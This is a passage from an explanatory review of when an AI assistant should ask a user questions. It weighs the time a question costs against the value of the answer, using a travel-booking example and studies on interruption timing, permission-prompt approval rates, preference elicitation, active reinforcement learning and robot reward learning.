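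The advice on timing has held up better. *Counting the Wait* (2026) reports that later research shows interruptions at the boundaries of a task reliably disrupt people less than those in the middle of a step. *Souffleur* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a suspended goal fades from memory and the person has to retrieve it. A warning before the interruption shortens the time needed to resume the task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture or security.

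The assistant may do best to wait if a question would take less of the user's time later. Suppose it is 60% sure that Ruth wants an aisle seat, and choosing wrongly loses her the equivalent of 10 minutes (s = 10). She is writing a proposal, so a question would take 6 minutes of her time now but only 1 minute in an hour. There is a 20% chance that the aisle seats sell out in the meantime. Acting now loses 4 minutes on average, and asking now loses 6. Waiting loses 2 minutes on average: 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 because she may miss a seat she wanted, plus 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the question, which the assistant asks only if aisle seats are left.

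The assistant still has to recognise when it is a bad time to ask. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry* (2025) holds back suggestions when a programmer is typing fast or making many corrections. An assistant that books travel sees much less of what its user is doing, though her calendar may help it tell when she is busy.

### Approval without reading

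People can also spend less effort on a question by answering it without reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked for permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Nearly all of the commands may have been safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

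An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, but these caveats are unlikely to fully explain such a low refusal rate.

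An approval given so freely is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and people approve every safe one. If they refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, an approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.87%. If they refuse 5%, it lowers the chance only to 0.95%.

Answers about preferences could get worse in the same way, though security prompts don't show how fast. Suppose the assistant is 75% sure that Ruth wants the aisle and her answers are right 90% of the time. With s = 10, asking her is worth 1.5 minutes. If tiredness lowers her reliability to 70%, below the assistant's own confidence, her answer is worth nothing. An assistant that still assumes 90% will switch to the window when she taps it, although the chance that she wants the aisle is about 56%, so it will have used her time and made a worse booking.

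Ruth can also refuse to answer. If she ignores one question in five and the assistant learns nothing from her silence, asking is worth only 80% as much, and the break-even confidence at c = 1 and s = 10 falls from 0.9 to 0.875. She may also turn off questions permanently. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Suppose each needless question carries a 1% chance that Ruth turns off all future questions, which would have saved her an hour in total. Each needless question then loses her another 0.6 minutes on average. A model limited to the current conversation leaves out this loss.

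### Questions the user cannot answer

Sometimes the user is willing to answer but has no preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so some may have been guesses.

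The paper also includes a shopping test with simulated users who form preferences only when the agent gives them the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help them form their preferences in up to five turns. No model exceeded 56% on this second task in any of the three product areas. A test that assumes users can answer anything rewards agents for asking as many questions as possible, which real people would find tiresome and often useless.

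A question about fare classes might be of this kind for Ruth. If she doesn't know how the fares differ, the bare question takes her a minute, and she either can't answer or picks at random, which the assistant may record as a lasting preference. An explanation might take 3 minutes and have a 75% chance of producing a real answer. If that answer would save her 6 minutes, explaining saves her 0.75 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 minutes on average. So the assistant needs to estimate the chance that she can answer as well as what the answer would be worth. That chance varies from person to person. In the sweater study, gender was the only feature that everyone handled in the same way.

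### Inferring the price from behaviour

Since nobody can look up c, the assistant could try to infer it from what the user does. Suppose Ruth answers a question that would save her 3.5 minutes and ignores the next one, which would save her 2.5. If she knows these values and chooses accordingly, and c is the same for both questions, her c lies between 2.5 and 3.5 minutes. With enough such choices, the assistant could narrow the range or learn how her c varies during the day.

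However, people may stop answering for reasons other than effort. Participants in the image study could answer up to 15 questions per picture, but the median was three. That might suggest that answering was a burden, yet the same people answered fewer questions from the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough. The better assistant's questions were also longer, though, and may have taken more effort to answer. We can't tell these explanations apart from the number of answers alone. Payment may also have affected how many questions people answered, since they received an hourly wage and the promise of a bonus.

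Data from deployed agents are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The prompts may have become more annoying, but users may also have come to trust the agent or discovered the setting that allows this, and people who hated the prompts may have left before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that many of them were still willing to pay attention to the work but not to approve every step.

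An assistant could instead let Ruth set a limit or choose between "ask me more" and "ask me less". Zhang and colleagues make this choice easier by calculating how much task success a user would have to be willing to give up, per unit of effort avoided, for two policies to be equally good. In their customer-service tests, a limit of three questions was better than no limit for anyone who would give up more than about 2 points of task success, out of 100, to avoid one unit of effort. But Ruth may not know how much she would give up, and her choice on a quiet morning may not suit her on a busy afternoon. If the assistant can establish only that a question costs her between 1 and 3 minutes, then with s = 10 its break-even confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9. When it is 80% sure about her seat, it can't tell whether it should ask or act.

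## When does reuse in later tasks justify a question?

If Ruth has ten more flights to take, it is clearly worth asking which seat she prefers. When the agent is 80% confident in its guess, a reliable answer saves her an average of 2 minutes per flight, or 20 minutes in all, and she has to give it only once.

### One cost, many gains

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2026) gives an example in which asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each task that uses it by 0.05, on a scale where the best possible result for a task is 1. If only one task uses the answer, asking leaves the user 0.10 worse off. Over four such tasks, the answer gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so asking leaves the user 0.05 better off. An agent that counts only the benefit to the current task would never ask, however many tasks follow.

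If g is the gain per use and n the number of uses, the question is worth asking when

n × g > c, or equivalently n > c/g

The break-even number of uses is therefore the cost divided by the gain per use. Here it is 0.15/0.05 = 3, so asking yields a net gain from the fourth use onward.

In the single-task rule, an answer that removes all doubt was worth s(1 − p). If each of n uses gains that much, the assistant should ask when its confidence p is below 1 − c/(n × s). With c = 1 and s = 10, the threshold for Ruth's seat rises from 0.9 for one flight to 0.99 for ten. The newspaper (s = 1.5) was never worth a question for one morning, but if she will want one on two mornings, it is worth asking about at a confidence of 0.6.

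Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, put the same idea into a working system nearly two decades earlier. Their program, BusyBody, predicted whether a person was too busy for an alert, and it learned by interrupting her with a pop-up that asked. They valued each pop-up as

k × (expected value per alert after the answer − value per alert now) − cost of the pop-up

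where k is the number of future alerts the system will handle. A large k makes the system ask a great deal early on, and a small k makes it reluctant to ask at all. They replayed two weeks of records from a program manager and a developer. For the program manager, the system asked 6 questions and then predicted correctly 68% of the time. Asking whenever the prediction was uncertain took 88 questions to reach 67%, and asking at random took 169 to reach 59%. After subtracting the cost of the pop-ups, only the long-term calculation left either person better off. Two people are very few, though, and the researchers set k to the true length of the records, so the system had no doubt about how often it would use an answer.

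### What raises the break-even

An assistant usually has to guess how often it will reuse an answer. Wang and colleagues show that if every use gains the same amount, the expected number of uses must exceed c/g to justify asking. Suppose the break-even point is three flights, and one in five of Ruth's errands involves a flight. The assistant should then ask only if it expects her to give it more than 15 errands. If she is likely to stop using the assistant after ten, it shouldn't ask.

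Later uses may also be worth less than earlier ones. Ruth may stop using the assistant, she may value a minute today more than a minute next year, or her preference may change. Each of these removes a share δ of the value between one use and the next. The first use gains g, the second g(1 − δ), the third g(1 − δ)², and the total never exceeds g/δ however long she keeps the assistant. The table shows the effect on the question that loses 0.15 when asked and gains 0.05 per use.

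| Value lost between uses (δ) | Uses needed for a profit | Most the answer can ever gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No limit |
| 10% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 7 | 0.17 |
| 40% | Never | 0.125 |

Once δ is larger than g/c, here one third, no amount of reuse justifies the question. A preference that is rarely used is more likely to reach this limit because it has more time to change between uses. With a chance of change of h = 0.02 per task, a preference that matters in every fifth task has about a 10% chance of changing between uses (δ ≈ 0.10), which hardly affects the break-even point. For a preference that matters in every twentieth task, the chance is about 33%, so the question would almost never be worth asking. The calculation assumes that an outdated answer is useless but not harmful. If the assistant keeps acting on it with confidence, it may do worse than if it had guessed,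 which would raise the break-even point further.

The gain per use also depends on what the assistant would have learned without asking. In the hotel floor example, a wrong room wastes 2 minutes of Ruth's time, and the assistant is 60% sure of her preference. If she objects to every wrong room, the assistant makes at most one mistake before learning what she prefers. Asking then saves her 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes on average, whether she stays one night or fifty, which is less than the 1 minute it takes to ask. If she objects to only one wrong room in ten, acting without asking wastes about 5.2 minutes on average over ten nights, so the question is clearly worthwhile. Reuse therefore justifies asking most when users rarely complain. Wang and colleagues avoid this complication by considering only preferences that the agent can't find in the user's history or reliably infer from it.

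### Valuing an answer and choosing when to ask

Counting an answer's value across tasks does not require asking early, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose Ruth is booking a hotel and the assistant doesn't know which airplane seat she prefers. There is a 30% chance that she will never fly, and otherwise she will fly four times. As before, asking subtracts 0.15 and each use of the answer adds 0.05. Asking during the hotel booking is worth 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.01 on average. Waiting until she books her first flight is worth 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.035, because the assistant then asks only if she flies. Both calculations count all four flights and differ only in when the assistant asks. An assistant that waited for the first flight but counted only that flight would not ask at all, because 0.05 is less than 0.15.

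Even when a question has positive long-term value, the agent may do better to ask it later. Asking early can be better if the user has a quiet moment now, or if the first task that needs the answer would raise more questions than she will tolerate at once. Wang and colleagues found an example of the second case in tests that limited the total burden of questions to 0.5 per task. A restaurant booking needed both the distance the user would travel (0.2) and her budget for the meal (0.4), so in the best schedule the agent asked about the distance one task earlier.

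### Planning for tasks the agent can see coming

An agent that knows its future tasks doesn't have to predict whether it will reuse what it learns. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that packs a known series of objects alongside a person. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it a new one, ask how she wants the object handled, or leave the object to her. The paper treats this choice as a facility location problem, the kind a company faces when it decides which warehouses to open. The company pays once to open each warehouse, then pays for every customer the warehouse serves. Teaching the robot to handle a mug is like opening a warehouse, and the later mugs are the customers it can serve.

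Before asking about a preference, the program works out a low-cost plan for all the remaining objects under each possible answer. It averages the costs of these plans, adds the cost of the question, and asks the question if the total is no higher than the cost of its current plan. As a result, the robot usually learns about objects that keep coming back and leaves one-off objects to the person.

On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, this planner averaged 1.5 preference requests over four runs, compared with 14 for a method that asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The planner's total cost was 870, against 1,075 for the other method, which wasted many of its questions on objects that it then left to the person. But the planner's advantage depends on the costs. In a simpler simulated task where the cost assigned to teaching was low, every method learned everything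 and ended with the same total cost. The planner also requires advance knowledge of which objects are coming, and it assumes that the person's preferences stay the same.

### Estimating reuse when the future is unknown

A web assistant has no list of next year's errands. Wang and colleagues call its problem Active Preference Acquisition (APA), and use the same name for their method. They define the Prospective Personalization Value of a missing preference m as

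PPV(m) = expected sum of the gains from knowing m in all tasks still to come − cost of asking about m

The penalty for asking a question combines the user's effort with a separate term for disclosing something sensitive. The sum leaves out the current task because the researchers consider questions about it ordinary clarification.

APA estimates this value in several steps. A language model first looks through a catalogue of 27 user attributes and picks up to ten unknown ones that could be useful later. It then forecasts how the remaining tasks will divide among 16 types, such as flights, restaurant bookings and recurring meetings. For each type, the program has three sample tasks, and it calculates what an answer would be worth in each of them, much as the one-task rule does for the current task. The estimated benefit of an answer is

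Σ_f n_f × R_f × I_f

where n_f is the expected number of tasks of type f, R_f is the share of sample tasks of that type in which the preference plays a part, and I_f is the average gain in those samples.

Suppose the assistant expects Ruth to book two flights and two conference trips. The seat matters in all three sample flights, with an average gain of 0.05, and in two of the three sample trips, with an average gain of 0.06. The estimated benefit is 2 × 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 2/3 × 0.06 = 0.18. If the penalty for asking is 0.15, the question has a net value of 0.03. The program ranks its candidate questions by net value per unit of penalty and asks the best one that fits the limit for that task. After each answer it recalculates, since knowing the cabin class may make the seat less important. It keeps the questions it didn't ask and scores them again at the next task.

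The language model never rates how important a preference is. That seems wise, because Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the same model ranked the unknown facts by how much they were worth knowing. That version asked about every unknown attribute they had planted as a distractor, such as a favourite colour that affected no task.

### How much counting reuse helped

ActiveWebPref is a test designed to measure the value of each question exactly. Each synthetic user has a hidden profile and a sequence of 20 tasks in travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and conference work. About half of the profile is unknown to the agent at the start. For every task, the agent picks from a list of options, and the hidden profile determines how well the pick scores. A pick that breaks a firm requirement, such as a budget ceiling, scores 0, and other picks score between 0.2 and 1. A simulated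 user answers questions about single attributes but refuses sensitive ones, and a refused question still takes effort. All the language-model parts ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

The table gives averages per user over the first ten tasks for 180 test users. Net utility is the total task score minus penalties for asking and disclosure. The oracle is a reference policy that has access to the hidden answers and all future tasks.

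| Policy | Questions | Share that brought no gain | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | – | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 73% | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Let the model rank by importance | 11.3 | 74% | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Current-task valuation | 2.0 | 31% | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 39% | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 3% | 7.265 | 7.058 |

APA achieved about 84% of the task-score gain from asking everything, with just over a quarter of the questions. But it scored only 0.091 points higher than current-task valuation over ten tasks, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons). One reason the difference was small is that ten tasks allow little reuse. A preference that came up at all came up only about twice, and current-task valuation already asks a question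 whenever a single use justifies it.

APA and current-task valuation differ much more clearly on preferences that justify a question only if they are reused. Wang and colleagues identified the missing preferences whose value over the whole sequence exceeded the burden of asking and that fitted the limit on questions per task. Over 20 tasks, there were 576 such preferences, and 198 of them (34.4%) needed more than one use to justify a question. Over ten tasks, the share was 21.2%. At 20 tasks, current-task valuation acquired only 10 of the 198 (5.1%), while APA acquired 159 (80.3%).

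The ten exceptions all concerned the user's favourite cuisine. At the start, knowing the cuisine would have improved the result of any one task by at most 0.070, slightly less than the 0.075 penalty for asking. Once the agent had learned how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the gain rose to 0.095, so a single task was enough to justify the question.

Acquiring more of these preferences is not necessarily better. The oracle acquired 89 of the 198 (44.9%), yet those preferences raised the task score by 0.369 per user, compared with 0.307 for APA. No real agent could achieve part of this lead, because the oracle knows the answers and can skip a question that would only confirm the agent's guess. Still, APA's estimates were poor. Over ten tasks, the rank correlation between the values it predicted and those the oracle calculated was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order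 and 0 no relation.

The oracle also acquired none of the 198 before the first task that could use them, while APA acquired 92 of them early. The oracle counted reuse fully and still waited, which supports the distinction between valuing an answer and asking for it early. This doesn't prove that waiting is better, because the oracle postponed a question by design whenever asking early and asking late were equally good.

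If reuse explains APA's advantage, the advantage should grow with the number of tasks, and it did, though not steadily. APA was slightly behind current-task valuation at one, three and five tasks, but led by 0.091 at 10 and 0.175 at 20. The growth from one task to 20 was statistically significant, but no difference at any single number of tasks was significant after correction. Among the 120 users with at least one preference that depended on reuse, APA had a statistically significant lead of 0.263 at 20 tasks. The researchers also generated 16,560 more users and kept the 60 with the most such preferences. APA's lead for them at 20 tasks was 1.296, which shows how large the effect can be for users with many such preferences, but not how common those users are.

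The forecast of future tasks made almost no difference. Net utility was 6.755 with the forecast and 6.760 when the researchers instead assumed that all 16 types of task were equally likely. They suggest that the test may be too regular for a personal forecast to help, or that the small model forecasts badly, but they haven't tested either explanation. A forecast might matter more in real life, where some people fly every week and others never do. Another simple rule, which ignored reuse and asked first about whatever had the largest effect on any type of task, scored 6.683, but only under a limit that stopped it from spending more on questions than APA had spent on the same user. With a looser limit on each task and no overall limit, it asked about everything and scored 4.904.

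The per-task limit also works against the purpose of the method. At 20 tasks, it blocked questions in 26 cases where reuse would have justified asking, because the question exceeded the limit for any single task. An allowance that accumulates over several tasks would let the agent ask. A more basic weakness is that all the results come from one artificial test. The users were synthetic, their answers were always clear and correct, their preferences never changed, and the program knew the exact burden of every question. The results show that preferences worth asking about only because of reuse can be common, and that an agent that considers only the current task misses them, but not how common they are among real users.

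### When one answer is not enough

In ActiveWebPref, one answer is enough to learn the preference, but other preferences take several. Suppose the assistant regularly books one of two hotels for Ruth and can ask her after each stay how it was. One good night is weak evidence about which hotel is better. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study this kind of problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It receives the reward from every choice, but c is deducted from its total each time it chooses to see how large the reward was. The researchers call the long-term value of this information the central question of the field.

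The agent has to value a whole run of reports together, as with the paired questions about seats and taxis. One more report on a hotel usually leaves the agent's favourite unchanged, so it is worth nothing by itself, and multiplying that value by 60 nights still gives zero. An exact calculation is possible in simple cases, but the number of situations to consider grows as n to the power 2K for K options over n rounds. That is about 13 million for two hotels over 60 nights, and about 2 × 10²¹ for six hotels.

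Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row it would take to bring its second choice level with its favourite. It also estimates L, the total loss it should expect if it committed to the favourite for all the remaining rounds. It keeps paying for observations as long as

c × m < α × L

where α is a setting for how eager the agent is to ask. Suppose α = 1, the assistant would need four reports to change its mind, and each takes Ruth 1 minute. If committing to her usual hotel loses her half a minute per night on average, then with 20 nights left L is 10 minutes, so the assistant should keep asking. With six nights left, L is only 3 minutes, and it should settle on the usual hotel. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best rival, but its performance held up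 better when the cost of a question changed.

The best policy in this setting is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round and the agent learns nothing, it enters the next round with the same beliefs and fewer rounds left to use an answer, so asking still isn't worthwhile. This argument assumes that every round offers the same options. Ruth's errands vary, so the assistant may reasonably skip the seat question during a hotel booking and ask it when she books a flight.

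Krueger and colleagues also tried a rule for tasks with several steps, in which the number of observations is proportional to the value of the information and the number of repetitions still to come, and inversely proportional to c. This rule keeps the agent from asking about steps it can't avoid. For example, the opening position in chess is the same whatever a player does, so the player doesn't need to know how good it is. The rule did well in a test with many such steps, but in others it asked too much. In one of those, an agent that never asked did remarkably well when c was high. The researchers describe these experiments as limited.

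Standard learning methods can fail completely when observations carry a penalty. In many of them, the agent explores by assuming that an untried option is good until experience shows otherwise. It therefore has a reason to try the option, but not to accept a penalty to see the result, because it plans as if it already knew the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty. The agent has to press the button to discover the best policy, even though the best policy is never to press it.

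*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) reports a related problem for agents that plan by simulating the future. In the first program, the simulated agent could accept a penalty to make an observation, but it then carried on without using what it had learned. Observations therefore appeared to bring a penalty and no benefit, so the real agent rarely made them and had little experience from which to build better simulations. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn from its simulated observations. Ruth's assistant could do the equivalent by simulating the next six months of bookings twice, once with her answer in its notes and once without it, and making each simulated booking according to those notes.

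## How should the rate of asking fall as the agent learns about the user?

Each useful answer leaves the assistant with less to ask Ruth, so its query rate should fall over her 60 errands. How fast it falls depends mainly on how many things she has preferences about and how consistent she is about each. Two small models show these effects separately.

### Running out of new preferences

Suppose every task depends on exactly one of 20 equally likely preferences, and one answer settles a preference for good. Suppose also that a question is always worth asking the first time a preference comes up. At task t, the assistant then asks only if none of the t − 1 earlier tasks involved the same preference. Each earlier task had a 19 in 20 chance of involving a different one, so

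query rate at task t = 0.95^(t − 1)

The rate of asking is 38% at task 20, 8% at task 50 and 0.6% at task 100. Over 60 errands the assistant asks about 19 questions on average, 13 of them in the first 20 errands and fewer than two in the last 20.

Real tasks draw on preferences less evenly, with some coming up more often than others. If preference i matters in a share w_i of tasks, the query rate at task t is Σ_i w_i × (1 − w_i)^(t − 1), and rare preferences keep this sum high for a long time. Suppose half of Ruth's tasks involve one of five common preferences (10% of tasks each) and the other half involve one of 100 rare ones (0.5% each).

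| Task | Query rate, 20 equal preferences | Query rate, 5 common and 100 rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 38% | 52% |
| 50 | 8% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 30% |

By task 100, the assistant almost certainly knows all five common preferences, but it still asks on three tasks in ten. Someone who looked only at the query rate might think it had a bad memory. Each rare preference comes up about once in 200 tasks, so an assistant that asks only when it expects to reuse the answer would guess those preferences instead. Its query rate would fall much faster, so the same person might think it had learned Ruth's preferences better, although it would know less about her.

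The assistant should ask more often again when the user gives it a new kind of task. Suppose that after 60 errands under the first model, Ruth also starts handing over conference planning, which makes up half of her tasks from then on and involves ten new preferences. The query rate rises from 5% at task 60 to 52% at task 61, then falls to 19% by task 81. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that even a user with a long history is effectively new when a task involves preferences her history doesn't cover. So the assistant has to keep track of what it knows about each preference, and shouldn't reduce its questions on a fixed schedule, such as fewer each month.

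*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of agents' memory, shows how slowly the rate of asking can fall. It follows each user through 99 sessions over four months. A user has 28 preferences, and 23 of them each come up in only three of the 94 sessions where the agent can learn. If the agent needed one answer to learn each preference, it would have to ask in 28 of those sessions, or 30%, even with a perfect memory. The human study in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) gives some evidence that the rate also falls with real people. People working with an agent that had a memory needed fewer turns in each successive session before they were satisfied. But turns include corrections and repeated requests as well as answers to questions, so this doesn't measure the rate of asking directly.

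### When the user doesn't always want the same thing

In the second model, what Ruth wants varies by occasion. For client dinners she sometimes wants a quiet restaurant and sometimes a lively one, and the assistant doesn't know how often she wants each. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning it considers every share of quiet dinners from 0 to 100% equally likely. Whenever it asks, she tells it what she wants that evening.

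If her share of quiet dinners is θ, the chance that n answers in a row are all "quiet" is θ^n. Averaged over all values of θ from 0 to 1, this is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 quiet answers in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next answer is "quiet" when the first n were, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the assistant is wrong if it books a quiet restaurant without asking is therefore

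1/(n + 2)

This result is Laplace's rule of succession. If the assistant considers only the current dinner, it should ask while s/(n + 2) exceeds c. With c/s = 0.1, it asks at the first eight dinners. After eight agreeing answers, its chance of error is 1 in 10, so the expected benefit of asking no longer exceeds c, and it acts on its own from the ninth dinner.

A single disagreement delays the point at which the assistant stops asking. If k of the n answers were "lively" and the rest "quiet", the chance of error is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With one "lively" answer, the assistant needs 18 answers before it stops, and each further "lively" answer adds another ten. If Ruth wants a lively restaurant three times in ten, the chance of error settles at around 30% and the assistant should never stop asking. It has learned that her preference varies, but asking her still takes only 1 minute, while guessing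 loses 3 minutes on average.

The number eight also depends on the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives more weight to people who nearly always want the same thing. With that prior, the chance of error after n agreeing answers is 1/(2n + 2), so the assistant asks only four times.

### How many tasks are left, and whether the user corrects mistakes

An assistant that considers later dinners should ask more than eight times. After eight agreeing answers, a ninth question only breaks even for that evening's dinner. But there is a 10% chance that Ruth will say "lively", which would tell the assistant that it had been about to stop too soon. If her answers keep agreeing and she never comments on its bookings, it should ask at least 9 times if there are 10 dinners in total, at least 12 times if there are 20, and at least 15 times if there are 60. (These minimums come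 from comparing two plans at each point: acting at all the remaining dinners, or asking once more and then choosing whichever of always asking and always acting looks better.)

Near the end of a sequence, the assistant should stop asking about new things even if it knows nothing about them. Suppose again that Ruth has 20 equal preferences over 60 tasks, but that an answer saves her only 0.4 minutes each time the assistant uses it. With c = 1, a question is worth asking only if the expected number of uses is above 2.5. A preference that first comes up at task t will come up 1 + (60 − t)/20 times on average, including that first time, which is above 2.5 only before task 30. So the assistant asks about every new preference up to task 29 and guesses about any that appear later. Its query rate drops from 24% at task 29 to zero at task 30, although on average it knows only 15 or 16 of the 20 preferences.

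This assumes that the assistant knows when the sequence will end. If every task has the same chance of being the last, the expected number of remaining tasks never changes, so the assistant has no reason to ask less as time passes. It should change its behaviour only when it learns something about when the sequence will end, for example that Ruth has cancelled her subscription.

As with the hotel floor, asking is worth less if Ruth corrects every mistake. The assistant then learns as much by acting as by asking, so it should ask about only the first eight dinners, even if there are 60 dinners instead of 10. Corrections also let it recover from stopping too soon. If it books a quiet restaurant for the ninth dinner and she says she wanted a lively one, its chance of error rises to 2 in 11 and it should start asking again. Without corrections, it would hear nothing after the eighth dinner and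 would keep booking quiet restaurants.

### Three rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a confidence threshold, where the agent asks until it is, say, 90% sure. A second rule compares the value of an answer with the burden of the question. In the second model, with c = 1 and agreeing answers throughout, the two rules lead to these numbers of questions:

| Decision | Loss from a mistake (s) | Questions with a 90% threshold | Questions with value minus cost |
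|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Breakfast | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Style of restaurant | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Venue for a client meeting | 50 | 8 | 48 |

A threshold therefore makes the query rate fall equally fast for small and important matters. With the second rule, the assistant stops asking about small matters almost immediately but may still ask about important ones months later. Its overall query rate falls gradually, even though questions about any single matter stop abruptly.

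The third rule needs neither c nor s. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), an agent learns to act as a particular person would. It keeps a set of hypotheses about how she chooses and sets aside the implausible ones. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the agent asks her with the leftover probability.

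Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses left about Ruth: that she picks a quiet restaurant 90% of the time, or that she does so 60% of the time. The minimums are 0.6 for quiet and 0.1 for lively, which add up to 0.7, so the assistant asks with probability 0.3. Once her answers have ruled out the second hypothesis, the minimums are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1, so it stops asking.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a travel agency whose three clients want restaurants with particular features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. A human agent chooses these features by intuition, with some variation from night to night, and a program learns to imitate her. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. Starting with about half a million hypotheses, the program asked her about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client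 left in any of 20 runs. Only three steps in eight require a recommendation, so the program asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero if one of the hypotheses is true.

This rule suits cases where an action the human would never take could be dangerous and nobody can quantify the harm. It suits Ruth's dinners less well. If she wants a quiet restaurant 70% of the time, the assistant will eventually be sure of that figure, stop asking, and choose at random in the same proportions. If she has a definite wish each evening, it will be wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), compared with 30% if it always booked a quiet one. An assistant that had to be 90% sure of her wish before acting would never stop asking. One that weighed the benefit of asking against the burden on Ruth would keep asking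 if a wrong choice lost her more than about 3.3 minutes, and would otherwise book a quiet restaurant every time.

### From information to value in robot learning

Research on teaching robots provides an early stopping rule of the second kind. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot showed a person two possible movements and asked which she preferred. It used her answers to estimate how much weight she gave to features such as speed or distance from obstacles. An earlier method chose questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict, so it might ask her to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Her answer would split the robot's hypotheses neatly, but she can't see the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* instead chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty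 when answering. This favours questions that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer.

The robot stops asking when every available question has an information gain smaller than its cost. The paper proves that this is the best time to stop, using the fact that answers overlap in what they reveal. In a list of questions fixed in advance, a later question can't be expected to add more information than it would if the robot asked it now. So if no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is either. The taxi example, where two answers were useful only together, doesn't contradict this, because the robot measures how much information it gains, not how much its decisions improve. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A bit about Ruth's newspaper counts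 as much as a bit about her destination.

The proof also leaves a gap when the robot chooses each question based on the last answer. Suppose the best first question yields 2 bits, and any answer to it allows a follow-up that yields 3 bits. If a question must yield at least 2.4 bits to be worth asking, the robot would stop without asking either, although together they yield 5 bits, more than the 4.8 needed to justify both. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, keeps the stopping rule but acknowledges that information gain lacks the stronger kind of diminishing returns that would cover questions chosen this way.

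To test the rule, the researchers had to express the cost of a question in bits. They simulated 100 random users and found the cost that would have made the robot stop asking each one when its estimates levelled off. They then used the average cost for 100 new simulated users in four settings, including a driving simulation and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The results were similar when every question had the same cost and when the cost also favoured questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature.

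This shows that a cost tuned on some simulated users also works for others, but it doesn't show that the robot stops when a person would want it to. The researchers chose the cost to match the point where learning slowed, and never measured how burdensome the questions were. They tested their method on 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Participants found the questions easier than those from the earlier method, but everyone answered 15 questions from each method, so the experiments didn't test the stopping rule.

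In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) valued a question by the expected improvement in what the robot does next, instead of by information gain, and let the robot ask during a task. In a study with 22 people, a simulated car on a busy motorway could ask, for example, whether to slow down or change lanes to overtake. It asked when the value of the best question exceeded a threshold. The researchers compared it with a car that asked when it was uncertain how good its best action was.

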